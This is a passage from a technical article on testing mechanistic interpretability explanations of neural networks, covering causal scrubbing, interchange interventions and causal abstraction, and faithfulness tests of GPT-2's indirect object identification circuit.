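The hypothesis in the second row corrects a mistake in the first. A string such as ")(()" has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but can't be balanced, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 treat such strings as unbalanced. Adding this to the hypothesis cut the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. The team noted that they could not have told from the original 88% that anything was missing. On random strings the two versions of the test nearly always agree, so a slightly wrong description can still score well.

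More detailed hypotheses permit more swaps, so their errors have more chances to change the model's output. To test the claim about head 2.1, the algorithm fed the head a different string at every position. Evidence of imbalance at one position is enough to make the head signal an imbalance, so one unsuitable string among about 40 could change the answer. Redwood Research concluded from the scores that the explanation was reasonably accurate but subtly wrong in several places.

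One of the project's researchers later pointed out that a constant guess would have a lower loss than the scrubbed network. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and a program that always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.573, compared with the scrubbed network's 1.22. If this constant guess replaced shuffled labels as the baseline, the final hypothesis's score would drop from 72% to about −113%, and the best hypothesis in the table would drop from 93% to about 48%.

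The researcher defended the result by arguing that the network is extremely confident, even after scrubbing, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. He expected that simply rescaling the scrubbed network's outputs would bring the loss well below that of the constant guess. The accuracy figures give this some support, since the scrubbed network was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. A colleague replied that he didn't object to such evaluations, but that nobody else should be expected to care about worse-than-constant scores without a very extensive justification.

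I think the colleague has a point, and another of the team's experiments makes the scores harder still to read.

 

When the algorithm replaced the input that heads 1.0 and 2.0 receive from an earlier head, 0.0, with head 0.0's output on completely random strings, the network still recovered 84% of the loss. The hypothesis in which head 0.0 supplies the relevant information scored only four points higher. So most of a high score can come from parts of the network that the claim being tested isn't about.

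The scores also cover only random strings. The network's training data included tricky strings that other networks had misclassified, but the team left these out of the scores because this network does poorly on them too.

### Induction heads

The team's other example was a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each. Some of its heads perform induction. If the text contains "Dursley" and later reaches "Durs" again, these heads help the model predict "ley". In the usual account, an earlier head records at each token which token came before it, and the induction head attends to a token whose recorded predecessor matches the current token.

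*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that this account recovered only 35% of the loss. Its three parts recovered 51%, 79% and 90% when tested separately. The team then let more information through, for example by having the heads match on the last three tokens, and successive versions recovered 62%, 76%, 91% and 86%. They preferred the last version to the 91% version because it made more specific claims about the first layer.

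The baseline here was a loss of 0.213, measured with the induction heads running on unrelated text. The intact model's loss was 0.160, so the percentages are shares of that 0.053 gap. They aren't comparable with the scores on the parenthesis network.

### What the check costs

The computation required is roughly the number of samples times the number of paths through the interpretation graph, because every path from input to output can carry a different input. Testing the final parenthesis hypothesis took up to 51 inputs per run: four each for heads 1.0 and 2.0, 42 for head 2.1 and one for everything else. Over 2,000 runs, that is about 100,000 passes through parts of a tiny network.

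The number of paths can grow quickly in a deeper graph. If a hypothesis had 12 layers with ten important nodes each, and every node fed every node in the next layer, there would be about 10¹² paths. Suitable inputs can also be hard to find. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at three exact positions and a particular last name at three others. The dataset probably contains only one such text, so there is nothing to swap it with.

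The check estimates an average over one distribution of inputs, which avoids the hardness of checking the whole domain. There are about 2.2 trillion strings of up to 40 parentheses, and the check would take the same amount of computation if there were a trillion times as many. According to the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, the team suspected that rejecting every false explanation is NP-hard and deliberately chose a weaker kind of check.

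### False hypotheses that score 100%

In 2023 another group of researchers tested causal scrubbing on small graphs they had built, so they knew the right explanation in advance. One graph added four random digits in a fixed order, ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃. The group wrote a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders and resampled 10,000 times per hypothesis.

The loss was 0 for the correct order and 68.2 for shuffled labels. Exchanging x₀ and x₁ made no difference because the graph adds those two first. Other changes raised the loss, which tended to be higher when more of the order was wrong. Under the hypothesis that the graph adds x₂ and x₃ first, for example, the algorithm holds their sum fixed but lets x₀ and x₁, which the node really adds, vary freely.

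The method failed on a graph that makes mistakes of its own. Its input is three digits followed by either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the right answer is the sum of all four numbers. The graph computes this sum and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. A false hypothesis has the graph ignoring the last number, which permits the algorithm to replace that number at random:

| Last number in the reference | Last number after the swap | Error before | Error after |
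| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 4 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average error after scrubbing is still 2, and the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Half of the swaps changed the output, but the increases and decreases in error cancelled out.

This kind of cancellation requires a network with room to improve. The parenthesis network has almost none, but a related problem occurred there. When the team made its hypothesis about head 2.1 more specific, the score should have fallen, but it rose from 77% to 84%. Under the new version, the parts of the head's input came from separate strings, which diluted misleading signals that a single string would have left at full strength. The team judged the improvement unjustified.

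A false hypothesis can also add information that the network lacks. In an example from the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a network has to give the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code that it can't compute. Half of the questions are easy and score 2 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The rest are hard and score 10 or −20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The best policy is to guess on easy questions and answer "I don't know" on hard ones, which averages 0.25 points per question.

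Now suppose a researcher hypothesizes that the network computes the right answer to hard questions. For each hard question, the algorithm looks for inputs with the same value under this hypothesis. Half the time it finds an easy question on which the network's output matches the hard question's answer, and the scrubbed network scores 10 points. The average score rises to about 2.6. An increase that large would look suspicious by itself, but a smaller one could hide the drop in score caused by another false claim in the same hypothesis.

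### Explanations that permit the same swaps

The algorithm uses each node of the interpretation graph only to sort inputs into groups, so two descriptions that sort the inputs the same way permit the same swaps and get the same score. The 2023 group built a graph that compares 1/x₀ with 1/x₁ and proposed that it checks whether x₀ is greater than x₁. The hypothesis had a loss of 0, although the graph never compares the digits directly, because the two tests always agree for digits from 1 to 9.

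One of the method's authors replied that a more detailed hypothesis can help. A hypothesis with a single node that sorts a list fits any sorting method. If the hypothesis instead splits a particular method, such as quicksort, into several nodes, scrubbing can show that the network uses a different one. But the same problem applies to each smaller node, which still fits any computation with the same outputs.

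Two descriptions of a head may also agree on every string in the dataset but differ on other inputs. If every test string that starts with "(" also had some other property, scrubbing could not show which of the two the head detects. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey, makes a similar criticism.

### Looking for the worst swap

In the discussion that followed, the same author regretted having presented causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses, and preferred to see it as a way to derive one strong prediction from a hypothesis. The prediction is that if the hypothesis is right, making all the permitted swaps at once will leave the average unchanged. This describes the method fairly, but effects can still cancel out in the average.

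Another suggestion was to average the absolute difference between the loss before and after scrubbing on each input. In the example with the extra 2, the differences are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so the average is 1 and the false hypothesis no longer looks perfect. But an explanation then has to account for every random quirk of the network, including those that don't affect its average performance. Even a hypothesis that matches the output on every input can leave out parts of the network. A reply under the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a network that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). A hypothesis with a single sin(x) component would reproduce the output exactly but miss two components that cancel.

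The most demanding proposal is to search for the permitted swap that increases the error most. In the same example, swapping −1 for +1 doubles the error from 2 to 4. Improvements elsewhere can't offset this increase, because the score no longer involves an average. The appendix describes a related scheme in which an adversary adds details to a hypothesis, and a large change in the score means the original left out something important. The team didn't know how to combine the two hypotheses when the adversary redraws the network in an incompatible way. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a draft of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call the freedom to redraw graphs one of the method's biggest theoretical problems.

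Looking for the worst swap also brings back the computation that sampling avoided. The output must now stay the same for every permitted combination of swaps, and checking this is like checking every input in a domain. The final parenthesis hypothesis has up to 51 places to fill from a pool of 100,000 strings, which makes up to 10²⁵⁵ combinations. Even if the hypothesis ruled out nine in ten strings at every place, up to 10²⁰⁴ combinations would remain.

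A cleverer search might not need to try every swap, but probably no fast method works every time. For the network y OR F(x), the explanation that it copies y permits any swap of x, so finding the worst swap again means solving SAT. If F is true on only one of a huge number of assignments, random swaps will almost certainly miss it, and the explanation will appear to recover 100% of the loss.

Restricting the swaps to a short list of inputs doesn't remove the difficulty. If a hypothesis lets each variable take its value from a different input, two inputs can produce every possible assignment, provided one has every variable at 0 and the other has every variable at 1.

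A partial search can still be useful, since any harmful swap it finds is a counterexample. But the worst case is a poor measure of how wrong a hypothesis is, because a single bad swap is enough to reject a nearly correct explanation as well as a useless one.

### Use since 2022

Causal scrubbing helped persuade some of its inventors to give up interpretability research. In a later review under the original post, one of them wrote that the method's main contribution had been negative results, and that the team abandoned the research a few months afterwards. The reviewer wrote that few others took up the method because it is tedious to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and the field isn't very focused on checking whether explanations are faithful. The reviewer would rather judge techniques that use a network's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another researcher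 replied that the method had worked decently on many toy models, and that a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up well.

Surveys still cover causal scrubbing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists it as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit. The other is interchange interventions, which swap internal values in both a network and a simpler causal model and compare the two. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) recommends causal scrubbing for testing whether a proposed structure is enough to explain a network's behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cautions that the results depend heavily on the researcher's initial hypothesis.

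Resampling is probably more widely used than the full causal scrubbing algorithm. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to averaging. It also notes that results depend on the replacement value, the measure and the reference distribution, and that researchers often don't state these choices.

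The more recent *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) still uses an average, but specifies the distributions of inputs and swaps over which it is taken. It treats scores from causal scrubbing and similar methods as estimates of that average, and adds confidence bounds that remain valid even if the researcher checks the results as they come in. The researcher can also concentrate on swaps that have already caused failures, and the method reweights the results so that the estimate still refers to the original distribution. This makes rare failures easier to find, but each one affects the final score only in proportion to how often the original distribution would produce it.

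## Interchange interventions on networks small enough to enumerate

Causal scrubbing makes only the swaps that should leave the output unchanged. Most explanations also predict how the output will change under other swaps. Interchange interventions test those predictions, and on a very small network a researcher can test all of them.

The theory behind the method is causal abstraction. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two give matching results. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory and shows that activation patching, circuit analysis and several other methods are special cases of it.

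### Base and source inputs

An interchange intervention is a form of patching that uses two inputs, a base b and a source s. The network runs on b, but one component takes the activation it has on s. The explanation pairs that component with a variable in the algorithm, so the researcher also runs the algorithm on b with that variable set to the value it has on s.

Write N(b, s) for the network's output after the swap and A(b, s) for the algorithm's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested pairs on which they agree:

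accuracy = (number of pairs with N(b, s) = A(b, s)) / (number of pairs tested)

If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing. A test that used only such pairs would measure how often the algorithm and the network give the same output.

### All 16 pairs for a two-bit network

Take a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is on:

h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂)

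h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise

Suppose one researcher thinks the neuron h₂ computes V = (x₁ AND x₂), and that the output is 1 when at least one bit is on and V is 0. Another thinks h₂ computes V = x₁, and that the output is 1 when V differs from x₂. Both algorithms give the right output on all four inputs, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish between them.

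When the base is 1, 0 and the source is 0, 0, the neuron h₂ is 0 on both, so the swap has no effect. The network still outputs 1, as the AND explanation predicts. The other explanation predicts an output of 0, because V changes from 1 to 0 and becomes equal to x₂.

With four inputs there are 16 pairs. Each cell below lists the outputs for the sources 0,0, then 0,1, then 1,0, then 1,1.

| Base | Network | If h₂ computes x₁ AND x₂ | If h₂ computes x₁ |
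| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 |

The AND explanation scores 16 out of 16 and its rival scores 9. The check takes 20 runs of the network, four to record h₂ and 16 with a swap. For this one neuron, it covers every combination of input and possible h₂ value.

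Causal scrubbing would use only ten of these 16 pairs, because it permits a swap only when V has the same value on the base and the source under the AND explanation. In five of the six pairs it excludes, the algorithm predicts a changed output. Causal scrubbing also never intervenes on the algorithm, so Geiger and colleagues treat it as a related test of whether the network still works after the swaps. It is broader in that it replaces activations throughout the network, whereas an interchange intervention leaves everything outside the chosen component running on the base input.

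### Exact and approximate abstraction

A single mismatched pair refutes exact abstraction. Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction for explanations that are only roughly right. The researcher chooses how to measure the difference between the two results, which probability distribution over interventions to use, and how to combine the differences into one number. Interchange intervention accuracy counts a match as 1 and a mismatch as 0 and takes the average. An earlier definition of approximate abstraction by other researchers takes the largest difference instead, much like the search for the worst swap in causal scrubbing.

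Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety might require a perfectly faithful explanation on some kinds of input, while a rougher one would be enough on others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a method that fits this idea. It looks for groups of inputs within which the explanation passes every swap, rather than reporting one score for all inputs.

### How the number of pairs grows

A network with n input bits has 2ⁿ inputs and therefore 4ⁿ base-source pairs for each variable in the explanation. Swapping two variables at once, each with its own source, gives 8ⁿ combinations.

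| Input bits | Inputs | Swaps of one variable | Swaps of two variables at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1 billion |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1 trillion | about 10¹⁸ |
| 30 | about 1 billion | about 10¹⁸ | about 10²⁷ |

At a billion swaps a second, testing one variable on every pair of inputs takes about 18 minutes for 20-bit inputs and more than 36 years for 30-bit inputs. The 20-token prompts considered earlier form about 10¹⁸⁸ pairs.

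Geiger and colleagues exhaustively checked a slightly larger example than the two-bit network. The input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has one variable for each pair. The 81 possible inputs allow 6,561 swaps of a single variable and 531,441 swaps of both. The team had set the network's weights by hand to follow the algorithm, and the network passed every test.

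The pairs that use the same input as base and source cover every input, so confirming a perfect score is at least as hard as checking the outputs on every input, which is coNP-complete.

### Sampling the pairs

Researchers usually test a sample of pairs. *PLOT* (2026) defines the accuracy score as the fraction of evaluated pairs that agree, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines causal abstraction itself relative to a dataset of input pairs. An explanation can therefore satisfy the second definition exactly and still be wrong about inputs outside the dataset.

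Random pairs may also fail to test the variable at all. Suppose an explanation includes a variable that is 1 only when all 20 input bits are 1. Only about one in a million random inputs meets this condition, so a test of 10,000 random pairs would probably never include one. A neuron whose activation is always 0 would then pass as that variable.

Researchers can prevent this by choosing a sample in which each variable takes both values often. Such a sample overrepresents rare cases, so the score may differ from the score on inputs the network receives in use.

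### Several explanations with perfect scores

More than one explanation may pass even a complete check. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one. Their main example computes the same function as the two-bit network above, but has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

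They first listed every circuit in the network, ran each one with all other components removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for every way to label the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They took two logical formulas for the function, tried assigning their intermediate steps to different groups of neurons, and scored each assignment by interchange interventions. Both formulas had assignments with perfect scores, 159 in total, not counting those contained in a larger one.

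Méloux and colleagues describe a second network of the same size that shows where some of the ambiguity comes from. One of its circuits has 24 consistent labellings. In 12 of them, one first-layer neuron computes "not both bits" and its neighbour computes "neither bit". In the other 12, the roles are reversed. Both neurons activate most when neither bit is on, less when one bit is on, and least when both are. To call such a neuron a logic gate, a researcher has to decide which activations count as 1, and the middle level can count as 0 or 1.

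The neuron h₁ in the worked example has the same ambiguity. Its activation is 0, 1 or 2, so it could stand for OR or for AND. Interchange interventions resolve the ambiguity in this case. If the researcher moves the AND variable from h₂ to h₁ and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged, the score falls from 16 to 6.

Swaps also ruled out most candidates in the second network. The circuit search there produced 114,230 labellings. The search from algorithms covered all 56 formulas of limited depth for the function, and only four fit, with 12 assignments in total.

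Some of the remaining differences are trivial. Two of the four formulas use the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron's high activation counts as 1 or 0. But the choice of neuron is a real difference. In both of these formulas, either of two first-layer neurons can hold the variable for "at least one bit is on", and each choice gets a perfect score.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median found by the search from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one assignment with a perfect score. Training a network to compute more functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

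Complete enumeration is infeasible for larger networks, but Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in part of one. They trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, separated out its last few small layers, and found 3,209 circuits in them that worked perfectly on the training images. If the rest of the network contains at least one working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

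How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. All explanations with perfect scores predict the same outputs on every input, so any of them will do for someone who only wants to predict the network's output. Someone who wants to edit the network needs to know which neuron to change, and someone who claims that a network does or does not represent a particular fact needs more than a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues discuss preferring the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity did not single one out either.

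### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

So far each variable has belonged to a neuron or a group of neurons, but in trained networks, information about one variable is often spread across many neurons that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search handles this by treating a layer's activations as a point in space and rotating the axes. The researcher expresses the base and source activations in the new coordinates, replaces one or more of the base's coordinates with the source's, and rotates the result back. Geiger and colleagues report that this works for a trained version of the shape-matching network, whose weights can't be interpreted by inspection.

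The researcher trains the rotation to raise interchange intervention accuracy, so a high score is partly a result of that training. A more flexible mapping can score higher just because training has more freedom to fit it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order. A language model's inputs can be listed, and the team argues that the other assumptions are reasonable in practice.

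The mapping works roughly as a lookup table. Since each input produces distinct activations, the swapped coordinates can identify both the base and the source. The mapping can then send each combination to an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts. Testing more pairs does not help, because the theorem guarantees a perfect score on all of them.

The theorem does not show that training will find such a mapping, so the team tested whether it does. They used a version of the shape-matching task with lists of four numbers in place of shapes, and trained each mapping on 1.28 million swaps. With rotations, accuracy dropped in the network's third layer, which would suggest that the variables are no longer present in a usable form. With a flexible non-linear mapping, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The non-linear mapping also scored over 80% on an untrained network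 with random weights.

They repeated the experiment with language models from the Pythia family. The models read a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and must name the recipient. The two smallest models never learned to do this, yet non-linear mappings aligned the algorithm with them too. With random weights, the alignment reached 100% for models of all four sizes.

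One algorithm, which stores the first list of numbers instead of the result of a comparison, scored near 50% with every kind of mapping. When the team cut the training set to 1,000 swaps, the non-linear mapping scored over 99% on those swaps. They concluded that a suitable mapping probably exists but was too complicated for their model to learn from the full set.

### Testing the mapping on new inputs

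A lookup table should fail on inputs it does not contain, and one of the experiments supports this. In the main language-model tests, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random network. On the trained network, the non-linear mapping still scored 100% and rotations did reasonably well.

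This is the most useful reply to the theorem, because it distinguishes a network that has learned the task from one that has not. A researcher can take the same precaution on a domain small enough to enumerate by training the mapping on some of the inputs and then scoring it on all the pairs. A perfect score is much weaker evidence if the mapping was trained on every pair.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes three other safeguards that reduce the problem but don't remove it: requiring each variable to have a separate part of the system, penalizing mappings that assume away real causal influences, and swapping several variables at once.

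### Restricting the mapping

Another reply is to permit only simple mappings, such as rotations or other linear maps. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear maps in its experiments. In the Pythia experiments, linear mappings scored higher as training went on, roughly in step with the model learning the task, while the most flexible mapping scored close to perfect from the start. The linear result looks more believable, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify this intuition.

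Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which mappings the researcher allows. They think the choice should depend on how well the resulting explanations generalize and predict. They knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear mapping, although some variables in small recurrent networks do. Allowing only linear mappings could therefore miss real structure in some networks.

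Linear mappings can also find structure that is not there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that chooses between "is" and "are". Suppose one number in its activations, g, is −1 if the subject is a man and 1 if it is a woman, but has no effect on the output. Another number, m, controls the verb, which is plural when m is above 0. For "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", m is −0.5, so the model correctly continues both with "is".

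Suppose a researcher swaps the sum g + m, changing both numbers equally. The sum is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. Replacing the first value with the second adds 1 to each number, so m becomes 0.5 and the verb becomes plural. The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

The team proved that linear maps can produce this illusion whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They then trained mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, and found one that made the verb depend on the subject's gender.

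The other main example is more plausible than that explanation, which nobody would seriously propose. A person adding 27 and 64 carries a one to the tens because the units add up to more than 9. The hypothesis, taken from a benchmark for interpretability methods, was that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has a variable for this carried one. The variable could not be found using rotations, but it could using the slightly more flexible mapping, and swapping its value changed the model's answers by ten, as predicted.

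The team then deleted the two directions that the mapping used, and the model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. A variable can therefore pass the swap test even if the model can do the task almost as well without it. The deletion does not prove that the model normally ignores these directions, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

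## A GPT-2 circuit tested on different sets of prompts

Nobody can run a language model on every possible prompt, so claims about its circuits rest on samples. One of the most studied circuits is in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification.

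### The task and the circuit

The team wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. On 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. According to Wang and colleagues, these heads find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

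| Heads | Role in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Duplicate token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads and induction heads | Detect the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Copy the name they attend to, usually "Mary", to the output |
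| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

To the team's surprise, removing all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. The team suspects that the model learned this backup behavior during training with dropout.

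To run the circuit alone, the team replaced the activation of every head outside it with an average. They took the average over sentences from the same template with three different names, like "When Mary and John went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in these sentences, so the average preserves information about the grammar but not about the repeated name. An average over the original prompts would also have preserved the information that a name is repeated.

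The team left the blocks of ordinary neurons in place throughout. The model can't do the task when all of these blocks except the first are removed, so the 26 heads depend on a lot of computation that the explanation doesn't describe.

### Three tests on the original prompts

To measure faithfulness, the team compared the circuit's average logit difference with the full model's. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's score. The comparison takes one run of the model and one of the circuit per prompt.

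A circuit can get a good score and still lack components that the model uses, such as backups. The team therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the two again. A complete circuit should stay close to the model whichever of its heads are removed. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and the team considered a full search intractable. When they removed random subsets, or one whole class of heads at a time, the gaps between the circuit and the model were small. They then built subsets one head at a time, choosing each head to make the gap as large as possible. This greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original score.

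The team also tried a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, better than the full circuit's by that measure. Removing random subsets was enough to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete. The greedy search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

The last test, minimality, checked whether every head in the circuit matters. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head's contribution visible. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's original logit difference, which is a fairly low threshold.

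### Statistical tests of six circuits

It is hard to judge 87% without something to compare it with. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the requirements for a circuit into statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption rejected only if the data would be very unlikely were it true. They set the threshold for "very unlikely" at 5%.

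In the three strictest tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is as good as it should be:

- Equivalence: the circuit does better than the full model on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the rest of the model's score on a prompt is statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing a connection from the circuit has a larger effect than removing a randomly added one, at least 90% of the time. The researcher tests each connection separately.

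The team applied these tests to six circuits. Two were in transformers compiled from short programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance. The other four were in trained models. Two of these, both in GPT-2 small, were the indirect object circuit and a circuit that completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The last two, for induction and for filling in variable names in Python documentation, were in much smaller transformers.

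| Circuit | Prompts on which it beat the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two compiled circuits | Scores identical | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The last result is unclear because Shi and colleagues list it as a pass in their main text, but write in an appendix that fewer than half of the circuit's connections stood out from the random ones.

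The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit can fail it and still match the model closely. One that always scored slightly below the model would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass.

A pass also needs caution, because it means only that the data gave no strong evidence against the circuit, which is more likely with few prompts. The team did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests let a bad circuit through. Their induction data had only 40 sequences of text, so the induction circuit may have passed the independence test partly for lack of data.

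The team also designed two more lenient tests that reverse the burden of proof, so a circuit passes only if there is evidence that it is better than random circuits. The indirect object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. The circuit is therefore far from arbitrary, even though the team could delete about 20% of its connections without making it noticeably less faithful. The tests take little compute, because the team's software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

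### Changing the prompts

Wang and colleagues tried some prompts outside their templates. One has John and Mary going to the store, adds the sentence "Mary had a good day", and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model has to complete. Both names now occur twice, so a model that discards repeated names should do worse. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was only 0.4%. The explanation had correctly predicted a weakness on new prompts. But the three-step method leaves no name to output when both are repeated, and the model still ranked the right one higher 77% of the time, so it must be doing something that the explanation leaves out.

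Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the prompts more systematically. They searched for a new circuit on each of several versions of the task, then scored it on the others. Four of the versions were:

- ABBA: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- BABA: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"
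- Passive: "When Mary and John went to the store, John was given a drink by"
- Three-person: the first clause names Mary, John and Sam, and the prompt ends with "John and Mary gave a drink to"

The answer is "Mary" in the first three and "Sam" in the last. For each version, the team used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 new ones to score it. Their main search method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters on each prompt, averages the estimates across prompts, and keeps the connections with the largest averages. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's connections, or about 1,600. The team replaced the activations on the other connections with activations from a similar prompt that had new names in place of the repeated ones.

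They defined faithfulness as

(circuit's score − fully patched model's score) / (full model's score − fully patched model's score)

where each score is an average logit difference. Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the fully patched model 0.5 and the circuit 2. The circuit's faithfulness is then 1.5 divided by 3, or 0.5. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's score, and 0 means it does no better than the fully patched model. Values can exceed 1 if the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does, and fall below 0 if it does worse than the fully patched model. A circuit at 1.2 is therefore as far from the model as one at 0.8.

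| Circuit found on | Scored on ABBA | Scored on BABA | Scored on passive | Scored on three-person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Passive | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Three-person | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On three-person prompts, the ABBA circuit scored 0.35, compared with 0.56 for the circuit found on those prompts. But the BABA circuit scored 0.68 there, and it also beat the passive circuit on passive prompts, by 0.85 to 0.52. Some of the low scores may therefore mean that the search found a poor circuit, so the ABBA circuit's score is not enough to conclude that the model handles three-person sentences by a different method. GPT-2 small also gets only 61% of the three-person prompts right, compared with about 95% or more for the other versions.

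The team repeated part of the experiment with a slower search that patches each of the model's 32,491 connections in turn. The four circuits scored between 0.87 and 1.06 on their own versions. The ABBA circuit still dropped to 0.54 on BABA prompts, but the BABA circuit scored at least 0.93 on ABBA, BABA and passive prompts. One circuit can therefore cover several sentence structures, and a researcher who used only ABBA prompts would probably have missed part of that circuit.

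Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of versions across four tasks and three models. They counted a transfer as a failure only if faithfulness dropped by more than they would expect from redrawing the test prompts. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. For this task in GPT-2 small, the only pair where neither transferred was ordinary names and labels such as "Person X". The circuits for that pair shared 30% of their combined connections. Circuits found on two halves of the same set of prompts shared 58%, so even redrawing the same kind of prompt changes much of the circuit that the search finds.

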